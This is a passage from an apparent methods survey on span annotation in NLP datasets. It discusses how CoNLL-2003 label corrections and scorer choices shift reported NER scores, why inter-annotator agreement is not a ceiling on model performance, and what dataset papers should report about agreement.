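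Disagreement among models may help find ambiguous cases. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that models tend to disagree with each other, and with people, about the same texts that divide careful human annotators. That evidence concerns labels for texts, not spans. People and models might also disagree about a long list of names because it is easy to miss one, not because the names are ambiguous.

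A more direct test is to show annotators their differences, without names attached, and ask whether they still stand by their versions. If an annotator withdraws a mark or accepts one they had missed, the difference was probably a slip. If both still defend their versions after rereading the guidelines, the text or the rules probably allow both. An adjudicator who already reviews every difference could record this with little extra work, and keep the alternative answer only when both annotators stand by their versions.

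## How annotation choices change reported model scores

Suppose annotator A marks spans a, b, c and d in a text, and annotator B marks a, b and e. Model X predicts a, b and c, and model Y predicts a, b and e. The models' exact-match F1 scores depend on whose spans become the gold standard.

| Gold standard | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator A's spans | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Annotator B's spans | 0.67 | 1.00 |
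| Union | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Intersection | 0.80 | 0.80 |

X is clearly better if A is right, Y is clearly better if B is right, and the two programmatic compromises give a tie. An adjudicator would have to rule on c, d and e, but d can't affect the ranking because neither model predicted it. X wins if the adjudicator accepts c and rejects e, and Y wins if the adjudicator does the reverse. More generally, when two models mark the same number of spans, their ranking depends only on the spans that just one of them marked. Those are probably the harder cases, where annotators disagree too, so a few doubtful labels can decide a close comparison.

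### Four corrections of one dataset

CoNLL-2003 shows how large such effects are in practice, because several teams have corrected its labels and scored the same kinds of model on the corrected versions. In *Identifying Incorrect Labels in the CoNLL-2003 Corpus*, Reiss, Xu and colleagues (2020) found 421 wrong labels among the 5,648 in the test set, about as many as the 400 or so errors that a model with an F1 of 0.93 makes there. They estimate that 17 years of progress on the dataset, from an F1 of 0.888 to 0.934, amounts to only about 300 fewer errors.

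In *CrossWeigh*, Wang, Shang and colleagues (2019) had five trained annotators check the test set under the original guidelines, with two annotators per sentence. They corrected 186 sentences, or 5.38 per cent. The six models they rescored each gained between 0.8 and 1.2 points of F1, and their ranking did not change. Two models that had scored 90.64 and 90.65 ended up 0.40 points apart, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that the cleaner test set separates models better. That gap is weak evidence, since one of the two models' scores had a standard deviation of half a point across five training runs.

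Reiss and colleagues corrected 1,320 labels across the whole dataset, and existing models' scores fell. Pooled Flair, a name-recognition model from 2019, gained 1.0 point on the test set that Wang's team had corrected (93.14 to 94.13) but lost 0.7 on Reiss and colleagues' version (93.22 to 92.56). The scores probably fell because Reiss and colleagues also changed some annotation rules. Under the original guidelines, "Japan" in a football report is a location even when it means the team, and they relabelled many such names as organisations. A model trained on the old labels still predicts "location" for these names, which now counts as an error.

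Retraining supports this explanation. Pooled Flair did best when the training and test labels followed the same rules. When trained on the corrected labels, it scored 94.04 on the corrected test set but only 92.56 on the original one. It also scored 92.56 when trained on the original labels and tested on the corrected set. By contrast, BERT, an older language model, gained almost a point on the original test set when trained on the corrected labels.

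Reiss and colleagues write that their corrections did not change the ranking of the 16 systems that entered the original 2003 competition, but their table of scores shows small changes in the middle. The fifth and sixth systems swapped places, and the eighth dropped to tenth. The top four and bottom six kept their places. Each system that dropped had been within 0.4 points of those that overtook it.

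Rücker and Akbik (2023), in *CleanCoNLL*, went further. Starting from the version by Reiss's team, they linked names to Wikipedia pages, which makes it easier to see whether "England" means the country or the football team. They also trained models on most of the data and reviewed the names in the rest on which model and label differed. Compared with the original, they changed 7.0 per cent of all labels and 9.4 per cent of those in the test set. They then trained four kinds of model on each version of the dataset:

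| Labels | FLERT | Biaffine | ACE | Flair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.94 | 93.84 | 93.56 | 92.77 |
| Wang and colleagues | 95.28 | 95.00 | 94.77 | 93.75 |
| Reiss and colleagues | 94.32 | 94.34 | 93.48 | 92.92 |
| *CleanCoNLL*, adjectives labelled by meaning | 96.78 | 96.59 | 95.41 | 93.27 |
| *CleanCoNLL*, final version | 96.98 | 97.08 | 95.89 | 94.21 |

The gap between the best and worst models grew from 1.2 points on the original labels to 2.9 on the final ones. FLERT and Biaffine, which use the same underlying language model, swapped ranks three times. The last two rows differ in only one rule. Rücker and Akbik first labelled "Italian" in "Italian team mate" as an organisation, because it refers to the national team. They later returned to the original rule, which labels such adjectives "miscellaneous". This raised Flair's score by 0.9 points and FLERT's by 0.2, and put Biaffine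 ahead of FLERT. The two leaders were only 0.1 to 0.2 points apart, with three training runs each, so neither is clearly better, but a paper that reported only one of these rows could have named either as the winner.

### Corrected errors and changed rules

It is unclear how much of the change in scores comes from fixing mistakes. Peng and colleagues compared a sample of the original English test set with *CleanCoNLL* and attributed most differences to changed guidelines and only 10.5 per cent to annotator error. Rücker and Akbik changed roughly 530 test labels, so that share would mean about 56 errors. Yet Wang's team corrected 186 sentences while keeping the original rules. Peng's sample was too large for chance alone to explain this gap. Peng's and Wang's teams probably separated mistakes from rule differences in different ways, which is easy to do when the original guidelines are vague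 or the original annotators applied them inconsistently.

Rueda, Álvarez Mellado and Lignos (2024), in *CoNLL#*, tried to keep the two apart. They compared earlier corrections of the test set, settled each difference by the original guidelines and left the training data unchanged. Two of the earlier versions, one by Wang's team and one called ReCoNLL, differed on 276 tokens. Rueda and colleagues sided with Wang's team on 69 per cent of these, with ReCoNLL on 27 per cent and with neither on 4 per cent. They then compared the result with the labels from Reiss's team and adopted that team's labels in only 4.86 per cent of disagreements, mainly because they did not accept the new rules.

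Three models trained on the original data each gained more than two points on this test set. LUKE rose from 94.44 to 97.10, ASP-T0-3B from 93.88 to 96.50 and XLM-R FLERT from 93.64 to 95.98, and their order didn't change. The guidelines were the same, so corrections alone can evidently raise scores this much. The corrections covered sentence breaks as well as labels. Rueda and colleagues repaired more than 60 faulty breaks, such as one that split "National Basketball Association" in two and made it impossible to mark the whole name.

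The best results on *CoNLL#* (97.10) and *CleanCoNLL* (97.08) are almost identical, but they are not evidence that LUKE and Biaffine are equally good, because the rules and training labels also differed. Rueda and colleagues also think it likely that the dataset was in the text these models were first trained on. A model that had memorised the original labels would repeat some of their mistakes, which would raise its score on the old test set and lower it on a corrected one.

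The method of correction can also favour some models. In the first round of review, Rücker and Akbik used a model of the same type as FLERT to find suspicious labels. Whenever a reviewer accepts such a model's answer, a prediction that counted as an error for that type of model becomes correct. If the model and the gold standard share a mistake, nobody reviews it. The reviewers corrected 521 of the 1,020 labels the model flagged, so they were not simply following it, but they could see which answer was the model's. Wang's team avoided this problem by checking every sentence, and the models they tested still gained about a point, so the selection of cases can't explain the whole increase.

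Rücker and Akbik also examined 100 of FLERT's apparent errors on each version of the dataset. FLERT was right and the gold label was wrong in 47 per cent of these cases on the original labels, 31 per cent on the version by Reiss's team and 6 per cent on *CleanCoNLL*. FLERT fell about 6.1 points short of a perfect score on the original test set. If wrong gold labels accounted for 47 per cent of that shortfall, its score without them would have been about 96.8, close to the 96.98 it reached on the new labels. However, the two people who judged the errors had also written the new labels, so they were likely to agree with their own rules.

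Peng and colleagues report that even in *CleanCoNLL*, 2.34 per cent of the entities are still ambiguous. If the share is similar in the test set, that is about 134 names, and a model that matched the chosen label on half of them would lose a little over one point. The best models score about three points below perfect, so differences of a few tenths between them may be due as much to luck on ambiguous names as to skill.

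### One output, two scores

Two scoring programs can also give different scores to the same predictions on the same gold standard. A model that chooses each token's label separately can, like a majority vote, produce an "inside" label with no "beginning" label before it, and the score can depend on how the scoring program handles it. Lignos and Kamyab (2020), in *If You Build Your Own NER Scorer, Non-replicable Results Will Come*, discovered the problem when they tried to reproduce the results of NCRF++, a popular toolkit, and kept getting lower scores.

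For example, a model that has often seen "Jones" as a surname may label "Jones" in "Charity Jones" as the inside of a person's name but label "Charity" as outside. The standard scorer from the CoNLL competitions treats "Jones" as a one-word name, so it counts both a wrong prediction and a failure to find the full name. The scorer built into NCRF++ appears to discard the fragment, so it counts only the missed name and gives a higher exact F1.

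The opposite can happen when a model labels both words of "John Newcombe" as inside a name. The standard scorer recovers the correct name, and the stricter one discards it. The first effect was stronger in practice. For models that chose each label separately, the stricter, built-in scorer gave test scores that were 0.52 or 0.58 points higher on average, depending on the labelling format. For models that take the order of labels into account, the difference almost disappeared. Lignos and Kamyab do not consider either scorer wrong, but scores from one can't be compared with scores from the other.

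Palen-Michel, Holley and Lignos (2021), in *SeqScore*, found similar differences on names in ten African languages. Discarding invalid spans gave F1 scores 0.61 points higher on average than repairing them, and more than 1.2 points higher in Kinyarwanda. Most of the individual differences were not statistically significant, but discarding gave the higher score in every comparison.

This could mislead a reader who compares Kinyarwanda scores from two papers. With repair, XLM-R scored 73.29 and multilingual BERT 72.14. With discarding, they scored 74.51 and 73.41. XLM-R is more than a point ahead under either rule, but if one paper reported XLM-R with repair and another reported BERT with discarding, BERT would appear slightly ahead, 73.41 to 73.29. Palen-Michel and colleagues therefore recommend that papers name the scorer and the repair rule. They also recommend checking the gold standard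 for invalid labels, since a scorer that discards them would delete names from the correct answers without warning.

### Is human agreement a ceiling?

Researchers often treat agreement between annotators as the highest score a model can reach, as *BAIT* does. On this view, if people agree with each other at an F1 of 0.80, a model can't meaningfully do better, and one that reaches 0.80 has solved the task. *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) describes one effect of this belief: a team led by Felix Hill paid for a new dataset of word similarities, partly because models had reached human agreement on the old ones.

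Richie and colleagues argue that human agreement does not set an upper limit on model scores. They cite a 2017 review by Boguslav and Cohen that found 20 systems in six papers that scored higher than human agreement, on tasks that included recognising entities in clinical notes. Boguslav and Cohen also searched for evidence of such a limit, with help from a professional search service, and found none.

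A single yes/no decision shows why no such ceiling exists. Suppose 80 per cent of suitable annotators would mark a certain phrase and 20 per cent would not. Two annotators drawn at random agree if both mark it or neither does, which has a probability of 0.8² + 0.2², or 0.68. A model that always marks the phrase agrees with a random annotator 80 per cent of the time. In general, if a share p of annotators gives the more common answer, a model that always gives this answer agrees with a random annotator more often than two annotators agree with each other, by

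p − [p² + (1 − p)²] = (1 − p)(2p − 1)

This is never negative when p is at least one half, and it is zero only if annotators are unanimous or evenly split. The model has an advantage because it is consistent, while each annotator sometimes gives the less common answer.

In simulations by Richie and colleagues, a model trained on two annotators' inconsistent labels agreed with the annotators more than they agreed with each other. The simulated annotators each labelled half of 1,000 training items, and both labelled the same 100 test items. In the simplest version, the annotators' average F1 with each other was 0.58, and the model's F1 with them was 0.67. In a second experiment, the annotators also differed in how readily they said "yes". The model learned a threshold between theirs, so it was closer to each annotator than they were to each other, and its advantage increased as their thresholds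 moved further apart.

A model can also agree with annotators more closely than they agree with each other when the labels are spans. The F1 between annotators A and B is only 0.57, but model X averages 0.76 against the two of them and model Y averages 0.79.

In some of the simulations, the model lost its advantage when it lacked information that the annotators had used. This may be why agreement seemed for so long to be a ceiling on model scores, since older models missed much of what people notice in a text. In the second experiment, the model beat human agreement in 46 of the 54 combinations of settings, and even one such case is enough to disprove the claim that agreement is a strict limit. The proportion doesn't indicate how often this happens in real projects, because Richie and colleagues chose the settings to produce both outcomes. Their simulated items were also much simpler than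 text, with one or two numbers as input and a yes/no answer.

A model is even more likely to exceed human agreement when the gold standard is adjudicated, because adjudicated labels are usually more accurate than one person's. Suppose annotators are right on 90 per cent of yes/no decisions, the adjudicated labels on 97 per cent and a model on 95 per cent, all with independent errors. Two annotators then agree on 82 per cent of decisions. Another annotator, who had no part in the adjudication, would match the adjudicated labels on 88 per cent, and the model would match them on 92 per cent. In the nursing notes described earlier, a single clinician found only 81 per cent of the identifying details in the final version. A program could find 90 per cent, which would make it better than the average clinician at this part of the task.

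The traditional view is partly right. Richie and colleagues found that agreement and model scores were positively correlated (0.48) across their simulations, so low agreement is a reason to expect low scores. Disagreement among readers also limits how well a model can match a new annotator. If readers split 80 to 20 over a phrase, no model can agree with more than 80 per cent of them. That limit is higher than the agreement between two annotators, and estimating it requires enough annotators to know how readers split.

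Errors in the gold standard also limit the score of a model that labels every item correctly. If 5 per cent of yes/no labels are wrong, that model scores 95 per cent, and a model can score higher only by repeating some of the mistakes. A score above human agreement may therefore mean that the model has averaged out the annotators' slips, or that it has learned the habits of whoever produced the gold standard. Either could explain Model Y's perfect score against annotator B.

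### Random and systematic disagreement

Whether a model ignores annotators' errors or learns them depends mainly on whether the errors form a pattern. In one CoNLL-2003 training sentence, the football result "Hapoel Haifa 3 Maccabi Tel Aviv 1", the original annotators had marked only "Tel Aviv" instead of the club's full name. Wang and colleagues trained the same model five times, and each time it made the same mistake with this club in a test sentence. When they gave less weight to training sentences with suspicious labels, the model marked the full name in all five runs. The mistake lowered the model's score because the test label was correct, but it would have raised the score if the test label had contained the same error.

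Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, studied this effect with simulated data, so they knew the correct labels. They created 3,000 items with five possible labels, then made 200 versions of the labels with errors that imitated human annotators, with kappa ranging from 0 to 1. They trained a neural network on 2,000 of the items and scored it on the other 1,000 twice, once against the labels with errors, as a real project would have to, and once against the correct ones.

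When the annotation errors were random, the network's reported score was too low. The network learned the true pattern even from labels with low agreement, but it lost points wherever the test labels were wrong. When annotators overused one label and agreement was low, the reported score was too high, because the network learned to overuse that label and the test labels contained the same bias.

The kappa below which scores became misleading depended on how well the input predicted the correct label. When that relationship was very strong, annotators' overuse of a label inflated scores only if kappa was below about 0.55, but when it was weak, scores could be inflated even with kappa above 0.8. Many computational linguists had treated 0.8 as a guarantee of good data and 0.67 as tolerable. Reidsma and Carletta point out that this rule came from Krippendorff's work on correlations in content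 analysis, and that even there he required the disagreement to be random. No single threshold can guarantee usable data, because the same kappa can come from harmless noise or from a bias that the model will learn.

A small example with spans shows that the dataset with the higher agreement can even produce the worse model. Suppose a text collection contains 100 names, and developers train and test a model on annotator A's labels:

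| | Random misses | Systematic misses |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator A | misses 20 names at random | never marks the 20 sports teams |
| Annotator B | misses 20 names at random | marks all 100 names |
| F1 between annotators | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| What the model learns | to mark all 100 names | to mark 80 names and no teams |
| Reported F1 against A's labels | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| F1 against the correct labels | 1.00 | 0.89 |

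The example assumes a model that learns perfectly from plenty of similar text. Random misses do little harm to such a model because most names of every kind are still labeled. If annotators missed more than half of the names, the model would learn to leave names unlabeled. Random errors also harm real models trained on limited data, though usually less than a consistent bias of the same size does.

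In CoNLL-2003 fixtures such as "MINNESOTA AT MILWAUKEE", the original annotators labelled the visiting team as an organisation and the home team as a location, with one exception in more than 100 cases. Wang and colleagues left these labels unchanged because they were consistent and generally followed the guidelines. A model can easily learn this pattern and be scored as correct, but a program using the model to count team mentions would miss half the teams in every fixture list.

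The simulation by Reidsma and Carletta used only one input feature and two kinds of error, but real annotators make both kinds at once. Testing the idea on real spans requires training sets that differ only in their label errors, and a single clean test set. *NoiseBench* (2024) provides these for CoNLL-2003, with six noisy versions of the training labels, one clean version, and the *CleanCoNLL* labels for testing.

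A project can also look for patterns in its own disagreements. Reidsma and Carletta suggest taking only the items on which two annotators differ and testing whether one person's labels predict the other's. If they do, the disagreement contains a pattern that a model could learn. For two labels that annotators often confuse, it is enough to count how often each annotator chose each label when they disagreed. If two annotators disagree 50 times about whether a name is a location or an organisation, and one of them chose "organisation" in 45 of those cases, they are probably following different rules. A split of 26 to 24 looks more like noise. Neither test can detect a habit that both annotators share.

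## How to read the agreement figure in a dataset paper

A dataset paper usually gives one or two agreement figures, often with too little information to interpret them. Klie and colleagues examined how 591 papers that introduced text datasets at leading language-processing conferences described their quality control. People had labelled or written text for 298 of the datasets, and 52 per cent of these papers reported some form of inter-annotator agreement. Of the papers where adjudication applied, 46 per cent described the method unclearly or not at all.

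One expert, the study's first author, coded all the papers. This took more than 100 hours and included several rounds of checking, but Klie and colleagues could not measure agreement on their own codes because they had no second annotator. That matters little for simple facts, such as whether a paper contains a kappa value, but more for judging whether an explanation is clear, or for the overall grades, in which the expert rated the quality control of about 30 per cent of the papers as subpar. The sample leaves out workshop papers and favours popular datasets, so ordinary practice is probably worse than the results suggest, although some teams may have done careful work that they didn't describe. The collection ends in November 2022.

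More than half of the papers that reported agreement gave the number without comment. Another 27 per cent described it in their own words, and some of these called values below 0.3 "reasonable". Only 5 per cent compared it with an earlier study, and none gave a confidence interval. Of the 91 agreement values calculated on a subset of the data, 47 came from 200 items or fewer. Klie and colleagues recommend about 500 items, which is enough to estimate a kappa or alpha of 0.8 to within 0.05 if the items are independent. Spans from the same document rarely are independent.

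Only one paper used unitizing alpha for spans. The others used token-level coefficients or F1, or reported no agreement. Klie and colleagues suspect that few researchers know the unitizing measures and that the measures' complexity discourages those who do. They also report finding no formal analysis of F1 as an agreement measure, although Hripcsak and Rothschild had published one in 2005.

### Where 0.67 and 0.8 come from

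The best-known scales for interpreting agreement were designed for kappa and alpha. In 1977, Landis and Koch called a kappa of up to 0.20 slight, up to 0.40 fair, up to 0.60 moderate, up to 0.80 substantial and anything higher almost perfect. Krippendorff, writing for content analysts, considered labels reliable if alpha was at least 0.8, good enough only for tentative conclusions if it was between 0.667 and 0.8, and unreliable if it was lower. He later called 0.8 the absolute minimum and preferred 0.9. Computational linguists adopted kappa from content analysis after a 1996 paper by Jean Carletta.

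These scales contradict each other. A value of 0.65 is "substantial" for Landis and Koch, unreliable for Krippendorff, and "fair to good" on a third scale, from 1999. Klie and colleagues consider all such boundaries arbitrary, though they note that Artstein and Poesio found high cut-offs useful in their experience.

A single decision can also move a rare label from one band to another. In *BAIT*, one annotator found the bandwagon effect, an appeal to popularity, in three of the 50 articles, and the other found it in four. They agreed on 45 articles, and kappa was 0.23, or "fair". These numbers imply that both annotators found it in only one of the same articles. If they had both found it in two, with the same totals, kappa would have been 0.54, or "moderate".

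Applying the kappa scale to F1 or gamma is even harder to justify. Suppose two annotators mark the same 100 short spans in a long text, choosing between two equally common labels, and agree on the label for 80 of them. Exact F1 is 0.80, gamma is 0.90 and kappa on the labels is 0.60. On Landis and Koch's scale, these values would be "substantial", "almost perfect" and "moderate", although all three describe the same annotations. F1 is higher than kappa because it doesn't correct for chance, and gamma is higher still because it gives half credit when the labels differ.

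The scale is less misleading for token-level F1 on text with few labelled tokens, where F1 and kappa are nearly equal, but the same annotators' exact-match F1 may be far lower. James therefore recommends relative comparisons for F1 and gamma, and cites a proposal to replace universal cut-offs with benchmarks based on repeating the annotation.

### Five datasets from 2026

Researchers still calculate agreement for recent span datasets in very different ways. In *ClaimPT* (Campos, Sequeira and colleagues, 2026), two people annotated each of 1,308 Portuguese news articles. They marked quoted statements as claims, which a fact-checker could verify, or as non-claims, such as opinions and predictions. The table compares *ClaimPT* with four datasets from earlier sections.

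| Dataset | Annotators | Overlap | Measure and matching rule | When measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MisSpans* | a language-processing researcher and an English undergraduate | 30 pilot stories and 30 later ones | "exact" F1, with credit for the shared part of overlapping spans | pilot: after repeated discussion; later: after settling one type of dispute | 0.76 and 0.70 |
| *ClaimPT* | two per article, trained in communication studies | all 1,308 articles | F1, one-to-one, each boundary within four characters | after a curator's review, apparently on the uncorrected annotations | 0.50 for claims, 0.54 for non-claims |
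| *PubMedCausal* | ten, two per batch | all 30,000 passages | token F1, averaged over paired relations only | before adjudication | 0.92 for causes, 0.85 for effects |
| *Mining Legal Arguments in U.S. Corporate Case Law* | two law students | 10 of 42 opinions | unitizing alpha over characters, so no matching | before adjudication | 0.45 to 0.88, depending on the label |
| *BAIT* | two, trained in psychology and linguistics | all 50 articles | token F1, averaged over nine biases | before adjudication | 0.50 |

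The scoring rules alone can produce a spread as large as the one in the last column, so the column is not a ranking of the datasets. Suppose two annotators each mark four spans of five words, all with the same label, in an article of 1,000 words. Two of the spans are identical. On the third, annotator 2 starts and ends one long word later than annotator 1. Each annotator's fourth span is in a paragraph where the other marks nothing. The five papers' procedures would score these annotations as follows.

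| Procedure | Score |
|---|---|
| *ClaimPT*, F1 with a four-character tolerance | 0.50 |
| *MisSpans*, "exact" F1 | 0.60 |
| *Mining Legal Arguments in U.S. Corporate Case Law*, unitizing alpha | 0.69 |
| *BAIT*, token F1 | 0.70 |
| *MisSpans*, "relaxed" F1, any overlap | 0.75 |
| *PubMedCausal*, token F1 over paired spans | 0.93 |

*MisSpans* uses the word "exact" in an unusual way. In the paper's example, one annotator marks "cause serious long term" and the other marks "long term side effects". The procedure divides the text into three parts and counts "long term" as a match, so F1 is 0.50 instead of the 0 that the usual exact rule would give.

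The high agreement figures for *PubMedCausal* leave out every relation that only one annotator found. Agreement on whether a passage contains a causal relation was much lower, equivalent to an F1 of just over 0.5. If disputed passages contained as many relations as agreed ones, scoring the relations found by only one annotator as zero would lower the figure for causes from 0.92 to about 0.5, close to the results for *ClaimPT* and *BAIT*.

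Kunle-John and colleagues report 98 per cent raw agreement, but a kappa of 0.55, on whether a cause and its effect are in the same sentence. Relations that cross a sentence boundary make up only 3 per cent of the final dataset. Together, the raw agreement and kappa imply an F1 of about 0.56 for these relations.

Campos and colleagues likewise scored the details of a claim only where both annotators had found the claim. F1 was 0.80 for the claimant, the person or organisation making the claim. It would be about 0.40 if the calculation included claims that only one annotator had found, assuming these had as many claimants as the others.

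Agreement on the claims themselves was low partly because the annotators were inconsistent in applying a rule to leave out statements from sources that journalists treat as authoritative, such as the World Health Organization. Excluding documents that only one of them had annotated raised F1 for claims from 0.50 to 0.54. The curator later corrected these inconsistencies, so the published labels may be more consistent than either figure suggests.

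The agreement figures in *MisSpans* are probably higher because of when they were calculated. The pilot figure comes from 30 stories, after the two annotators had compared and discussed their annotations over several rounds. For the later sample, agreement was calculated after they had settled cases in which one had marked a long span and the other several short ones. In a false story about a goalkeeper, for example, one marked "multitudes of supporters are happy to see him vindicated at last", and the other marked only "multitudes of supporters" and "vindicated". When both versions were defensible, the short spans were kept. For a sentence like this one, that decision raises the paper's "exact" F1 from 0.67 to 1.

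Even within one dataset, how the labels rank by agreement can depend on the measure. In *Mining Legal Arguments in U.S. Corporate Case Law*, unitizing alpha is higher for background facts (0.88) than for conclusions (0.72), but an F1 that pairs spans by similarity of meaning is higher for conclusions (0.85) than for background facts (0.79). The label with the lowest agreement also changes, from procedural history under alpha to legal analysis under F1. One likely reason is that alpha gives long passages more weight, whereas this F1 weights every pair of spans equally.

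The agreement figure also depends on how it is averaged. The 0.50 for *BAIT* gives nine biases equal weight, although agreement ranges from 0.33 for hindsight bias to 0.66 for declinism, the belief that things used to be better. Pooling all the marked characters gives 0.57 for the same two annotators. This pooled figure depends heavily on illusory truth, which accounts for 57 per cent of the gold-standard spans.

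*BAIT* sensibly sets its human ceiling by scoring the annotators against each other with the same measures it uses for models. One of these measures scores whole triggers, which can consist of several spans. The annotators scored 0.50 on it, the same as their average token F1, though the two are calculated differently. The best model scored 0.22. But the paper scored models against adjudicated labels and gave them one-line definitions, while the annotators had a full codebook. The gap is large enough to show that the models did poorly under these conditions.

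*ClaimPT* also reports a model that exceeds human agreement. On non-claims, a fine-tuned BERT model reached an F1 of 0.69 with exact boundary matching, while the annotators reached only 0.54 with each other, even with the four-character tolerance. On claims, which are much rarer, the model scored 0.31 and the annotators 0.50.

### What a paper has to state

James advises choosing a measure based on the type of data, the number of annotators, and whether the project needs to correct for chance or handle missing annotations. To interpret the result, readers also need the following information.

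- Who the annotators were, how the project trained them and whether they helped write the guidelines. Agreement between a scheme's designers may rest on unwritten knowledge. James adds pay and deadlines, since hurried people may make superficial judgements and agree for the wrong reasons.

- How much text had double annotation, how the team selected it, and how often each annotator used each label. In *BAIT*, one annotator found negativity bias in 24 articles and the other in 11. The kappa of 0.47 is the highest value possible with those totals, so all 11 articles must be among the 24. The annotators differed only in how readily they applied the label, which kappa alone doesn't reveal.

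- Whether the annotators worked independently, and whether the team calculated agreement before resolving any differences. Otherwise the figure partly measures the effect of their discussions.

- The formula or software, as well as the name of the measure. Klie and colleagues found several papers that reported Cohen's kappa, a measure for two annotators, for items with more than two annotations, and ten cases in which the measure had no clear name.

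- The unit of comparison, the boundary tolerance, whether labels had to match, and what happened to spans without a partner. In the invented article above, these choices moved the score from 0.50 to 0.93.

- A result for each label, and the method used to average them. A user interested in procedural history needs to know that its alpha is 0.45, and an average of 0.65 over all five labels would hide this.

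- A confidence interval, preferably from resampling whole documents. A p-value is a poor substitute because, as James explains, it shows whether agreement differs from chance but not how precise the estimate is. Almost any two people who have read the guidelines will do better than chance.

- How the team produced the gold standard, and how many errors remain in it, because agreement describes only the separate annotations. The error rate also requires an explanation of who checked the labels and by what standard. Klie and colleagues describe TACRED, a dataset of relations between names, whose creators checked 300 examples and estimated that 6.7 per cent were wrong. A later team checked everything and found 23.9 per cent. A random sample of 300 is large enough to rule out chance as the explanation, so the two teams probably had different ideas of what counts as an error.

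- A comparison with a similar task, scored in the same way. Campos and colleagues write that agreement on identifying claims is typically between 0.3 and 0.5. Their F1 of 0.50 is at the top of that range, but they also report the same agreement as a Jaccard score (the number of matched spans divided by all distinct spans) of 34 per cent, which is near the bottom. The comparison is meaningful only if readers know which measure the earlier studies used.

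Some of this information is unnecessary if the team publishes each annotator's original spans, as Klie and colleagues recommend. Readers can then apply their own matching rule, calculate agreement for each label and resample the documents. They still need the paper to learn who the annotators were and whether they discussed the texts before marking them.
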